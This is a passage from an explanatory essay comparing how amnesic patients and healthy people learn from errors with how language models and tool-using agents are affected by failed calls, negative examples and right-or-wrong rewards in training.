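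After eight sessions, two of the patients could produce every word on both lists, though one of them learned the vanishing-cues list sooner. The other two never learned all the words. In their last three sessions, they produced about 70 per cent of the words taught with vanishing cues and 50 per cent of the others. Six weeks later, the patients as a group had measurably forgotten words from the other list but not from the vanishing-cues list.

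The patients came to depend heavily on the first letter. They needed an average of 1.9 trials to do without each of the other letters, but 8.4 to do without the first, which was the last to be removed. Four people without serious memory problems learned everything in two to five sessions, and the method made no difference to them.

This is fairly weak evidence that preventing errors was what helped, because patients could still guess wrongly before the next letter appeared, and the letters may have helped in other ways. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) also reports that Hunkin and Parkin later compared the same two methods and found that patients improved about equally with both.

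### Implicit memory or what remains of explicit memory

Hunkin and colleagues argued in 1998 that errorless learning works through patients' remaining explicit memory. Their patients learned words such as ARTIST from the letters AR, either after guessing or without guessing (errorless learning). Patients recalled words from their first two letters better after errorless learning. But it gave no advantage on a test of implicit memory, in which patients completed a fragment such as "– – T – S –" with any word that fitted.

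Page and colleagues point out that this test of implicit memory couldn't have detected the harm from errors. Wrongly guessing ARCHES or ARROWS might have primed a patient to produce those words again, but neither fits the fragment.

They ran their own experiment with 23 memory-impaired people, nine of them severely impaired. If the advantage of errorless learning depended on remaining explicit memory, the severe group should have shown little or no advantage. But when asked for the first five-letter word that came to mind, the severe group gave an average of 2.2 of the six target words after errorless learning and 0.8 after guessing. The moderately impaired group averaged 2.9 and 1.1.

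In a second experiment, participants wrote down each correct word during learning but not their guesses. Later they saw a mix of words and said which ones they had written. After errorful learning, the severely impaired group said they had written 78 per cent of the correct words, 50 per cent of their own wrong guesses and 9 per cent of new words. For the moderately impaired group, the figures were 89, 76 and 11 per cent. Both groups could tell familiar words from new ones but were poor at telling correct answers from their own wrong guesses.

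These results are good evidence that implicit memory is enough to produce the errorless advantage. They don't show that explicit memory never contributes, particularly in milder cases. But Page and colleagues also make the strong logical point that a memory detailed enough to mark BLEAK as a mistake would remove the advantage, because the learner could then reject the word.

### Healthy older adults

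Explicit memory declines with age, so older people might also learn better without errors. In *Errorless learning and elaborative self-generation in healthy older adults*, Lubinsky, Rich and Anderson (2009) tested 19 healthy older adults and 19 with mild memory impairment. When given a hint about each word's meaning, participants recalled 82 per cent of the words they had learned without errors and 60 per cent of those they had learned with errors. The two groups did about equally well.

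On a later test, participants completed word beginnings with whatever came to mind. The impaired group, unlike the healthy group, produced their own earlier wrong guesses more often than chance would predict. Yet hardly anyone in either group gave an old error as an answer on the recall test, so errors can make the right answer harder to recall even when people don't repeat them.

Other experiments found that trial and error helps healthy older people learn, according to Cyr and Anderson (2018), who ran them. They had noticed that psychologists tended to give young people tests based on meaning and older people tests based on spelling, so they gave each kind of test to 32 young and 32 older adults (Pacific Standard, *No Matter Your Age, Making Mistakes Can Help You Learn*). Guesses close in meaning to the answer helped both age groups and random guesses helped neither, according to *It's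 better for memory to make mistakes while learning* (2014), a press release from Baycrest, the institute where they worked.

Avoiding errors can improve recall even when a task depends on meaning. In a second experiment by Lubinsky and colleagues, participants guessed the last word of a sentence, which calls for meaning more than spelling, and errorless learning still led to better recall (78 against 64 per cent). *Prevention is better than cure* reports that both young and older adults remembered the correct drawer better when they learned without errors, and that errors interfered slightly more in the older group. Age alone is therefore a poor reason to prevent errors, much weaker than a learner's failure to remember the correction.

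### A failed call in a language model's prompt

A language model that uses tools, such as a calendar or a file system, is called an *agent*. The model writes a command, known as a tool call, and a program runs it and adds the result to the prompt. If the call fails, the program usually adds an error message and leaves the failed call in the prompt. Developers expect the message, which often includes an explanation, to help the model avoid repeating the mistake.

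*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this expectation on six models that are very small by current standards, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights. The models worked in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, for instance by leaving out a required detail or making a tool's name plural, so every model faced the same mistakes rather than its own.

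The main measure is the *corrective gain*, which compares the probability of the failed call before and after the failure goes into the prompt:

$$G = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C, a, o)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt before the attempt, $a$ is the failed call and $o$ is the error message. A positive gain means that the record of the failure made the same call less likely, as it should. The gain was negative for all six models, averaging −17.38 nats (natural logarithm units). This is about −1.03 nats per token, equivalent to multiplying the probability of each token in the failed call by 2.8.

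Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they never produced the failed call before the attempt, but reproduced it exactly in 19 per cent of cases afterwards. Almost all of these exact repeats came from three models of one family, SmolLM2, and two of the other three models never repeated the call exactly.

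### Copying and meaning

The prompt changes in two ways after a failure. It now contains the wording of the call, and it also contains the information that the call failed. To separate the two effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, $n$, which acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. This splits the change into a copying term and a meaning term:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log P(a \mid C, a, n) - \log P(a \mid C)$$

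$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \log P(a \mid C, a, o) - \log P(a \mid C, a, n)$$

The two add up to $-G$. Showing the largest model the call with a neutral message raised the log-probability of repeating that call by 11.67 nats. Changing the neutral message to an error message added another 2.24 nats, for a total of 13.91. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83 per cent of the effect.

A model that used the error message well would have a large negative meaning term. In the simulated office the term was slightly positive, perhaps because the message mentioned the tool again. Gumaan also tested three of the models on repairing faulty Python programs, using real Python error messages. There the meaning term was slightly negative, so the messages did push the models away from the faulty program, but the copying term was typically about 61 times as large.

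Some components of language models copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the current text and raising the probability of whatever followed it. Such copying should also favour the correct call, which shares most of its wording with the failed one. The correct call did become more likely, by 4.30 nats on average, but the failed call's log-probability rose by 13.12 nats more than that.

### Which remedies reduced repetition

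Gumaan rewrote the record of the failure in several ways. A longer error message that named the detail the model should have supplied had no measurable effect on repetition, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Quoting the failed call again inside the error message made repetition slightly more likely, and a second identical failure made it even more likely.

Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76 per cent of the average harm. On two of the models, the note "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well as the fuller description, as one would expect if the improvement came from removing the call's wording.

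In the next test, a model with about 500 million weights worked freely on 24 tasks, with up to six steps for each, so it now made its own mistakes. The model always chose the most probable next token. One remedy was a ban that prevented it from completing any call that had already failed.

| What happened after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failures that repeated an earlier one exactly | Runs that ended in a loop |
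|---|---|---|---|
| Call and error message stayed in the prompt | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| As above, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| A description replaced the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| The program deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Call stayed, with a ban on repeating it | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed attempt made repetition far more common. It restored the prompt that had led to the mistake, and a model that always picks the most probable token will respond to the same prompt in the same way. If it gives one wrong call a probability of 0.5 and the right call 0.3, it will choose the wrong one every time. A model that samples its answers would have a 0.3 chance of success on each fresh attempt, and about a 66 per cent chance of at least one success in three. So the result is a reason to avoid deletion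 when the model always picks the most probable token, but it doesn't show that a fresh start is always a bad idea.

Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. In one run, when the ban stopped the model from repeating a call, it wrote the same call with pieces of the error message added to the end. Nearly a fifth of the model's actions were ordinary sentences instead of calls, a problem that none of these remedies addresses. Only the instruction not to repeat raised the success rate, with four extra successes on 24 tasks. Gumaan leaves open why it helped.

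### Larger models and retries

Within each family of models, the larger ones showed a smaller effect because they copied less, not because they made better use of the error message. If the trend continued, the effect would vanish at about 38 billion weights. But leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, so Gumaan is right not to treat the figure as a prediction.

There is evidence that larger systems also perform worse when earlier errors remain in the prompt. Yang's *Why retrying fails* (2026), as described by Gumaan, analysed results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Yang estimated that the error rate was 7.1 times as high when a failed attempt remained in the prompt as when it didn't. Treating attempts as independent overestimated Pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, by 17.4 percentage points. Yang recommends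 clearing the prompt before a retry, which is reasonable when something else makes the new attempt differ from the old one.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested models on long tasks made of simple steps, such as keeping a running total. The researchers put wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy on later ones. More errors in the record led to more new errors, even in larger models. Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly did not show this effect. The experiment measured mistakes in general, so it doesn't show that large models repeat the same failed call, but it suggests that size alone won't stop earlier errors in a model's record from causing new ones.

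### How far the resemblance goes

In both the amnesic patient and the small model, producing or recording a response makes it more likely to recur, whether or not it was right. The patient has forgotten the correction, while the model still has the error message in its prompt. That message sometimes moves the model toward the right answer, but the model's tendency to copy the earlier response is stronger.

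The remedies therefore differ. A written reminder that the word isn't BLEAK would probably help a patient who could read it while answering, but a small model already has such a reminder, and making it more detailed didn't help.

Errorless learning keeps the patient from making a mistake and also gives them the right answer. Deleting a failed call removes the mistake without giving the model a correct call, so its original preference for the wrong one remains. Replacing the failed call with a correct one would be closer to errorless learning, but that is possible only if someone or some program knows what the call should have been.

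The patient's problem is also one of learning, while Gumaan's experiments leave the model's weights unchanged. They show that an error in the prompt can mislead a model, but they don't test whether training on errors does harm. Training on mistakes followed by repairs might even reduce the copying, because the model is trained to follow a wrong step with a different one. Gumaan suggests that training might remove the effect but did not test this.

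## Which errors to train on

A developer can train a model on its own errors, another model's or a person's. Some errors will be near misses and others absurd. The developer also has to choose how hard the questions should be, which determines how many errors there are.

### Guessing a wrong word and being given one

Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012), in *When and why do retrieval attempts enhance subsequent encoding?*, tested whether a wrong guess helps because of the guessing or because it brings another related word to mind. They had 120 students learn word pairs such as "tide" and "beach". One group saw each pair for five seconds. The other three groups first spent seven seconds on a different task. One group guessed the partner of "tide". Another studied a wrong pair, "tide–wave", knowing it was wrong. The last group completed the word in "tide–wa_ _", which produced the intended mistake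 on 80 per cent of trials.

| Before seeing the right answer | Related pairs recalled | Final answers that repeated the wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | – |
| Guessed freely | 68% | 2% |
| Studied a wrong word | 47% | 16% |
| Completed a wrong word from two letters | 39% | 19% |

The drop from 57 to 47 per cent could be due to chance, so being shown a wrong word may not have done any harm. The drop to 39 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

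The supplied mistakes were the words students most often guessed unaided, so many of the free guessers made the same mistake and benefited from it. Grimaldi and Karpicke think the free guessers benefited from searching for an answer. Someone looking for a partner for "tide" half-thinks of several sea words, often including "beach", and then learns "beach" more easily when it appears. Supplying the letters "wa" cuts that search short. This explains why a forced mistake doesn't help, but not why it hurts, and they suggest it hurts because the two words compete. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn from the size of the error, since a forced mistake is just as wrong as a free one.

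### Other people's mistakes

Pupils in a classroom mostly hear other people's errors. In *Learning from one's own errors and those of others*, Metcalfe and Xu (2017) imitated this with groups of three on a video call. For two thirds of the 90 general-knowledge questions, the experimenter asked one of the three, waited for a response and then gave the right answer. For the rest, she just read out the question and the answer.

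In all three experiments, with 33, 34 and 29 people, students remembered the answers better when they had responded themselves than when someone else had. This advantage appeared for both right and wrong responses, but in the last two experiments it did not appear when the person had stayed silent. The result for silence is hard to interpret, because students who stayed silent didn't know the answer, but they may well have known the answer when someone else stayed silent.

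Hearing other people's errors didn't help listeners in these experiments, and it did little harm. Hearing another person's attempt was worse than hearing just the answer only in the first experiment, and only when listeners knew in advance that they wouldn't have to respond.

Teachers sometimes deliberately give pupils a worked solution that contains a mistake. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared such examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving. The average benefit was 0.136 standard deviations, which would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It was larger when the materials explained the error or prompted pupils to explain it. This fits reasonably well with the word-pair results. A learner who sees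 a wrong word pair has nothing to work out, because there is no reason why "beach" is right and "wave" is wrong, whereas a faulty step in algebra is wrong for a reason that also applies to the next problem.

Students seem to learn more from their own failures than from other students'. The review *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* cites work by Manu Kapur in which students who tried a hard problem before being taught the method later scored higher than students who studied their peers' failed attempts.

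### Mistakes made on purpose

If a person's own errors are valuable, making some deliberately might help. In 2022, Sarah Wong and Stephen Lim reported that students in Singapore remembered scientific definitions better if they wrote each one with a plausible mistake and then corrected it than if they copied it out and underlined the key idea. In one experiment in *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration* (Wong, 2023), each student used two methods: making and correcting deliberate errors, and spotting and correcting errors that other students had made on purpose. The students did better with the first method on questions that required them to apply an idea in a different field, such as using an idea about vaccines to manage forests.

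It would be unwise to rely heavily on the reported benefit of deliberate errors. Mera, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2024), in *Erring on the Side of Caution*, ran two preregistered replications in Britain and found no benefit in either. In the first, 45 students recalled 38.3 per cent of the biology definitions they had deliberately got wrong and 38.1 per cent of those they had copied. The data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about six to one. The students may have struggled to invent plausible mistakes because the biology terms were unfamiliar, but the second experiment had the same result with trivia, for which anyone could invent them. The deliberate mistakes did no harm either, and made up only about 1 per cent of the wrong answers on the first experiment's tests.

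### A model's own errors and another model's

A weight update depends on the text and the probabilities the model gives it, regardless of who wrote the text. The update involves no search for related ideas that a supplied answer could cut short, so the human reason for preferring one's own errors doesn't apply to models.

Another reason to prefer a model's own errors is that the model is likely to repeat them. Penalizing an answer it hardly ever gives can lower that answer's probability only slightly.

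Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, used errors from both sources in different ways. They first fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights to imitate solutions by DeepSeek's R1, a much stronger model. They trained one copy on 19,000 solutions that reached the right answer, and another on 19,000 that reached a wrong answer to the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first copy scored 52.8 per cent and the second 41.7. A standard version of the model without this training scored 10.0.

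So imitating a stronger model's failures was far better than nothing, very unlike the effect of giving someone the word "wave". But the failed solutions were long and contained plenty of sound steps, checks and changes of approach, which the second copy probably learned from. The mistakes still hurt its performance, as the 11-point gap between the copies shows.

Yang and colleagues then tested training on a model's own errors. They had a model that could already reason at length attempt each problem 32 times. Training it only on its right answers made it worse than before on the 2024 AIME. They suspect that it had already seen many of the problems. All the methods that also used its wrong answers, mostly by penalising them, did better than training on right answers alone. Their own method, which did best, divided each wrong solution into steps, had two other models judge the steps, and reduced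 or reversed the penalty on the good ones.

Neither experiment shows whether a model's own errors are better training material than errors from another source. Testing this would require training two copies of a model in the same way on the same problems, one with its own wrong answers and the other with equally plausible wrong answers from elsewhere.

### Near misses in multiple-choice questions

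A wrong guess helps people learn only if it is related to the answer. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Yap, 2025), a conference poster reporting three experiments with 316 people, similarly found that deliberate mistakes improved memory more when they could compete with the right answer. The poster comes from the university where the deliberate-error effect was first reported, so this finding needs independent confirmation too.

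Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested closeness in a model with 7 billion weights, using school science questions. They fine-tuned one copy on right answers. They fine-tuned a second copy on wrong answers, so that it became good at producing them. To answer a multiple-choice question, they scored each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second:

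$$\text{score}(a) = \log P_{\text{right}}(a) - \log P_{\text{wrong}}(a)$$

Suppose the question is which substance is a compound, and the first copy gives "salt water" a slightly higher value (−0.9) than the correct answer, "table salt" (−1.0). If the second copy gives them −0.5 and −2.0, subtracting its values from the first copy's gives scores of −0.4 for "salt water" and 1.0 for "table salt", so the two copies together produce the correct answer.

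The original model answered 60 per cent of the test questions correctly. Fine-tuning on right answers raised this to 66 per cent, and subtracting the second copy's scores raised it to 81 per cent. Most of that gain came early, when going from 64 wrong answers to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of right answers usually added less than one point.

Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. Wrong options for the same question, such as "salt water", helped most, and wrong answers to other science questions helped less. But even nonsense, such as answering the question about compounds with "is playing the piano", raised the score to 70 per cent.

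Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science. They think the training brought out knowledge the model already had. Alternatively, the second copy may have learned what wrong options in these tests tend to look like. That is a particular worry for their other test, HellaSwag, where a program wrote the wrong options and the score rose from 85 to 96 per cent. The method also trains a model to be wrong and subtracts the result, rather than penalising anything. This works for choosing among options but isn't easy to use for writing answers.

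### Plausible wrong reasoning

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, studied closeness in full mathematical solutions. To get convincing errors, they trained a separate model by reinforcement learning, giving the highest reward to well-formatted solutions that reached a wrong answer through reasoning that other models judged to be good. They then used these solutions as the rejected answers in DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers were correct ones from the model being trained.

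For comparison, they used ordinary wrong answers, which come from sampling solutions and keeping those that fail. All the models had already been through reinforcement learning. Di and colleagues' printed averages divide the sum of seven test scores by eight, so these are recalculated:

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Then ordinary wrong answers | Then plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
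| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training on plausible errors improved every model, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 points, well below the 2.03 per cent in the paper's abstract. Training on ordinary errors made every model worse. Much of that decline came from one test, a set of hard four-option science questions. Two of the models trained on ordinary errors scored 21 per cent on it, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because they had stopped answering in the required form. Without that test, the Llama model scored higher after training on ordinary errors (28.5) than on plausible ones (27.8). The evidence for training on plausible errors is therefore weak, although it mostly agrees with Hamdan and Yuret's.

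The paper gives firmer support to a simpler precaution, which is to make sure that the rejected solutions are wrong. A developer who looks for near misses will find some answers that are actually right, and penalising those hurts the model's performance. Di and colleagues tested this on a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Its average on the mathematics tests rose from 33.3 to 34.5 when the rejected solutions had to be wrong, but fell to 27.0 when that requirement was dropped.

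The arithmetic of DPO suggests why an obvious error teaches less. The strength of the push on a pair is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}$$

where $g$ measures how far training has already widened the gap between the two answers. It starts at 0 for every pair, which gives 0.5. If the model quickly learns to tell a pair apart and $g$ reaches 2, the push falls to 0.12. Pairs that are hard to tell apart go on contributing for longer.

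Errors are therefore more useful to both people and models when they are close to the right answer, but apparently for different reasons. A related guess seems to help people by bringing to mind ideas connected to the right answer, while a near miss helps a model because it is hard to distinguish from the right answer. Errors far from the right answer also had different effects. Grimaldi and Karpicke's students gained nothing from guessing at unrelated pairs, but Hamdan and Yuret's model gained from nonsense. The experiments on models, rather than those on people, give developers some reason to prefer near misses.

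### The 85 per cent rule

If all the questions are easy, the learner makes few errors to learn from. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) calculated that the ideal difficulty for a simple kind of task is one where the learner is right about 85 per cent of the time. People often quote the figure as a general law of learning, though it was calculated for that kind of task.

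The learner has to choose between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Each trial offers evidence of strength $\Delta$ for the correct option, and a smaller $\Delta$ makes the trial harder. The learner perceives this evidence with random noise, and makes an error when the noise is large enough to tip the judgement the other way. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error rate is

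$$E = \Phi(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \beta = 1/\sigma$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The learner's skill is $\beta$, and learning consists of raising it. Wilson and colleagues assume that the learner does so by gradient descent on the error rate, so the speed of learning depends on how much a small gain in skill would reduce errors:

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial \beta} = \Delta\,\varphi(\beta\Delta)$$

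Here $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. Extra skill doesn't help when $\Delta$ is 0, because there is no evidence, and it helps little when $\Delta$ is very large, because the learner is already nearly always right. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $\beta\Delta = 1$, so the best error rate is $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.87 per cent.

The peak is fairly flat. By the same formula, a learner who is right 75 per cent of the time learns at 89 per cent of the top speed, and one who is right 95 per cent of the time learns at 70 per cent of it. Raising the difficulty as the learner improves matters more than hitting the exact peak. In this model, skill grows with the square root of time if accuracy stays constant, but far more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of time, if difficulty stays constant.

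The exact figure depends on the shape of the noise. The Laplace and Cauchy distributions, which have more extreme values, give 82 and 75 per cent. The derivation also assumes that there are two options, that the learner updates after each example, and that learning reduces the noise without changing its shape. Wilson and colleagues checked the rule in simulations of two small neural networks and of a model of how monkeys learn to judge moving dots. They didn't test it on people or animals, so the rule is still a prediction about human learning.

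### Pass rate and the size of the update

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has a different optimum. GRPO measures each attempt's reward against the group's mean and standard deviation. If the reward is 1 or 0 and a share $p$ of the attempts is right, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages are then

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

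Ignoring signs and weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average size of the push on an attempt:

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + (1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This push is 1 when half the attempts are right, about 0.71 when 85 per cent are, and 0 when all or none are. Chance widens the gap between problems the model solves half the time and those it solves 85 per cent of the time. With eight attempts at a problem of the second kind, 27 per cent of groups will be entirely right and produce no push. Averaged over groups of eight, the push is about 0.93 for the first kind and 0.56 for the second. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, also peaks when half the attempts are right, but its push falls faster, to about half its maximum at 85 per cent.

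The optima differ partly because a success rate of one half means different things in the two cases. When a learner chooses between two options, one half is chance, so those trials provide no evidence. A model that succeeds on half its attempts at a competition problem is doing far better than chance, and its right and wrong attempts provide a useful contrast.

The model used by Wilson and colleagues also differs from GRPO in what learning changes. In their model, learning sharpens the perception of evidence, which doesn't help when there is no evidence to perceive. GRPO makes right attempts more likely relative to wrong ones. If $\theta$ is the logarithm of the odds of success, a small increase in $\theta$ raises the success rate $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that increase, which is greatest when $p$ is one half. The 85 per cent rule therefore doesn't apply to choosing problems for GRPO.

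The GRPO formula also doesn't determine which problems are most useful to train on, because it gives the size of the update from one problem but not how much that update helps the model solve others. The model might learn a new method from a problem it solves one time in ten, but only become more consistent by training on one it solves half the time.

The formula does justify leaving out problems with a pass rate of 0 or 1, as DAPO does during training. Yang and colleagues did the same before training and kept 2,069 problems. Every method they compared used this filtered set, so their results can't show how much the filtering helped. The number of attempts used to estimate the pass rate also matters. A problem that the model solves one time in twenty has a 66 per cent chance of going unsolved in eight attempts, but only 19 per cent in the 32 that Yang and colleagues used. A filter based on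 a few attempts will discard many hard problems that the model could have learned from, and one applied only before training will go out of date as the model improves.

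## What the feedback should say

After an error, a teacher or developer can say that the answer is wrong, give the right answer, or explain the mistake. A program can mark a million answers right or wrong at almost no cost, but a person or a capable model has to read each mistake to explain it, so it helps to know how much a learner gains from each kind of feedback.

### Being told "wrong" and being told the answer

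Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues (2005), in *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?*, taught 258 people 20 words of Luganda, a language spoken in Uganda. Everyone saw each word twice with its English translation, for six seconds each time, and most then took two tests on the whole list. After each answer, some people saw the right translation for five seconds, some saw only "correct" or "incorrect", and others saw nothing. Everyone took a final test a week later.

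Only the people who saw the translations improved between the first test and the second. Those who got verdicts did slightly worse. When someone had answered wrongly on the first test, seeing the translation raised recall a week later by 494 per cent compared with no feedback. A verdict gave no reliable benefit over no feedback. After a right answer, feedback of either kind made little difference.

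Smith and Kimball (2010) describe a long disagreement over whether feedback works by strengthening right answers, as Skinner thought, or by correcting wrong ones. In the Luganda experiment, the benefit came from correcting wrong answers. But the translation also gave learners an extra five seconds of study, and the review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* suggests that feedback may help partly because it gives learners another chance to see the right information. This possibility matters for explaining the result, but much less for a teacher deciding what to tell a pupil.

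The verdict is so little use here because it rules out only one answer. Someone who learns that *leero* doesn't mean "river" still has thousands of English words to choose from (it means "today"). But on a multiple-choice question, a pupil who keeps trying until they are right (answer-until-correct feedback; Butler, Karpicke and Roediger, 2007) needs only a few verdicts to find the correct answer.

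### Adding an explanation

In 1995 the psychologist Robert Siegler asked five-year-olds whether spreading out a row of objects changes how many there are, a question many children of that age get wrong. All the children found out whether their answers were right. Siegler also asked some of them to explain their own reasoning, and others to explain how the experimenter had known the right answer. The children who explained the experimenter's reasoning learned the most. Because they had to produce the explanation themselves, this is stronger evidence for working out why an answer is right than for being told why. The result fits the algebra study, in which more discussion of why pupils had gone wrong went with larger gains.

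Reviews of the field suggest that feedback usually improves performance but often lowers it. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 effect sizes based on 23,663 observations. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of cases, which is more than chance would explain. In a later summary, they add that telling people they had failed and telling them they had succeeded had similar effects on average, so the harm doesn't come simply from hearing that one was wrong.

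Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, looked only at education, using 994 effect sizes from 435 studies. The average was 0.48 after they removed 35 extreme values, and 17 per cent of all the effects were negative. They also sorted the feedback by how much information it contained:

- Rewards and punishments, which carry very little information, had an average effect of 0.24.
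- Corrective feedback, meaning a verdict and usually the right answer, averaged 0.46.
- "High-information" feedback, which adds advice on how the student is managing their own attention, emotions or motivation, averaged 0.99.

An effect of 0.99 would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 84th, which is hard to believe for a change in the wording of feedback. That figure is an average of 42 effects, and the averages for the three types of feedback come from different studies, with different pupils and subjects. Studies that only compared pupils before and after also reported larger effects than studies with a control group (0.63 against 0.42), and journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations. The order of the three types is more believable than the sizes of their effects. The categories also don't match the ones a developer needs, because the middle one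 mixes verdicts with corrections and the top one includes more than an explanation of the mistake.

Feedback probably does some of its harm by lowering students' motivation. Of the effects on motivation, 21 per cent were negative, and most of those came from rewards or punishments that gave the student no information about the task. This evidence has no obvious bearing on language models.

### Missing by how much, and in which direction

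Feedback on a movement can show how far and to which side a person missed, or only that they missed. In *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, Izawa and Shadmehr (2011) had people reach for a target with their arm hidden under a screen. A cursor represented the hand, and the experimenters gradually rotated its path by up to 8 degrees, so people had to aim to one side to hit the target. One group saw the cursor throughout. Another group never saw it and knew only whether they had hit the target, because the target exploded when they did.

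Both groups changed their aim by about the same amount, 7.63 degrees with the cursor and 7.49 with only hit-or-miss feedback. But the hit-or-miss group's reaches were more scattered, and the two groups had learned different things. When asked to point to where their hidden hand had just been, people who had seen the cursor were off by nearly 9 degrees, because their sense of where the hand was had shifted with the cursor. The hit-or-miss group showed no such shift, and its learning spread less to targets in other directions. A third group, which saw the cursor only at the end of each reach, showed a shift in between.

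Learning from success and failure alone sometimes works better. *Explicit learning based on reward prediction error facilitates agile motor adaptations* also found that it left smaller after-effects once the disturbance was gone, but after everyone had learned to counter two different disturbances, only the people who relied on this kind of learning could adapt in time.

The hit-or-miss group could learn from verdicts because they succeeded often, on 76 per cent of trials. The zone that counted as a hit moved a little at a time. If it had jumped 8 degrees at once, they might have missed repeatedly with no clue which way to aim. Language models also depend on frequent success when they learn from verdicts.

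### How much a model can learn from a verdict

A verdict has two possible values, so on average it carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. For a learner who is right with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Being told only "right" or "wrong" gives a learner an average of 1 bit of information per answer when it is right half the time. When it is right 1 per cent of the time, the average is only 0.08 bits, because "wrong" was nearly certain anyway. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, call the reward in reinforcement learning "unreasonably uninformative", given how well it works.

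Training on right-or-wrong verdicts works because a model gets many attempts and often gives the right answer some probability already. When a check marks one of the attempts as right, the update makes that text more likely, so the model learns from a correction it wrote itself. People in the Luganda experiment who hadn't learned a word had one more try at it before the final test, and probably had no right answer in mind for a verdict to pick out.

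A small calculation shows how far this goes. Take two questions, each with a single right token. The model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 on the first question and 0.01 on the second. Fine-tuning on the correction pushes the token's logit up by $1-p$ every time. Now suppose that the developer instead samples an answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The same push happens, but only when the model happens to produce the right token, which it does with probability $p$:

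| Chance of the right answer | Push from a correction | Average push from a verdict | Verdicts needed to match one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 |

GRPO changes the figures but not the pattern. With eight attempts per group at the second question, about 92 per cent of groups are entirely wrong and produce no update. The model needs 299 attempts at that question for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. No pupil will guess at *leero* 299 times, but a developer with enough computing power can run that many attempts.

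So verdicts are worth using on problems the model already solves fairly often, and corrections help most on problems it almost always fails. (The next section covers penalising wrong attempts without rewarding right ones.) For a long problem, the correction also has to be a worked solution. The developer usually has the final answer, because the automatic check uses it, but fine-tuning on that answer alone would train the model to skip the working.

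### Corrected mistakes and critiques as training text

A stronger model can write worked corrections. In 2023, An and colleagues collected wrong solutions from several language models, had GPT-4 identify and correct the mistakes, and fine-tuned models on the results. This improved the models' reasoning, according to *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes work by Tong and colleagues, who had a larger model write the type of each mistake and the reasons for it, and improved smaller models by fine-tuning them on those explanations.

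Corrections from a model will sometimes be wrong. People have some resistance to false corrections, but fine-tuning has none built in. In *Memory and truth*, people who had answered a question correctly and then received a false correction were still right 87 per cent of the time on the final test, compared with 95 per cent after true feedback. If a model being fine-tuned gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the false "correction" 0.02, the update pushes the false answer's logit up by 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

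The developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to copy from. Song and colleagues therefore use critiques, which take less effort to write than full solutions and can come from users or an AI judge. The model attempts a problem, reads a critique and tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the second but hardly changed the first. This is a problem because users want a good answer the first time, without a critique.

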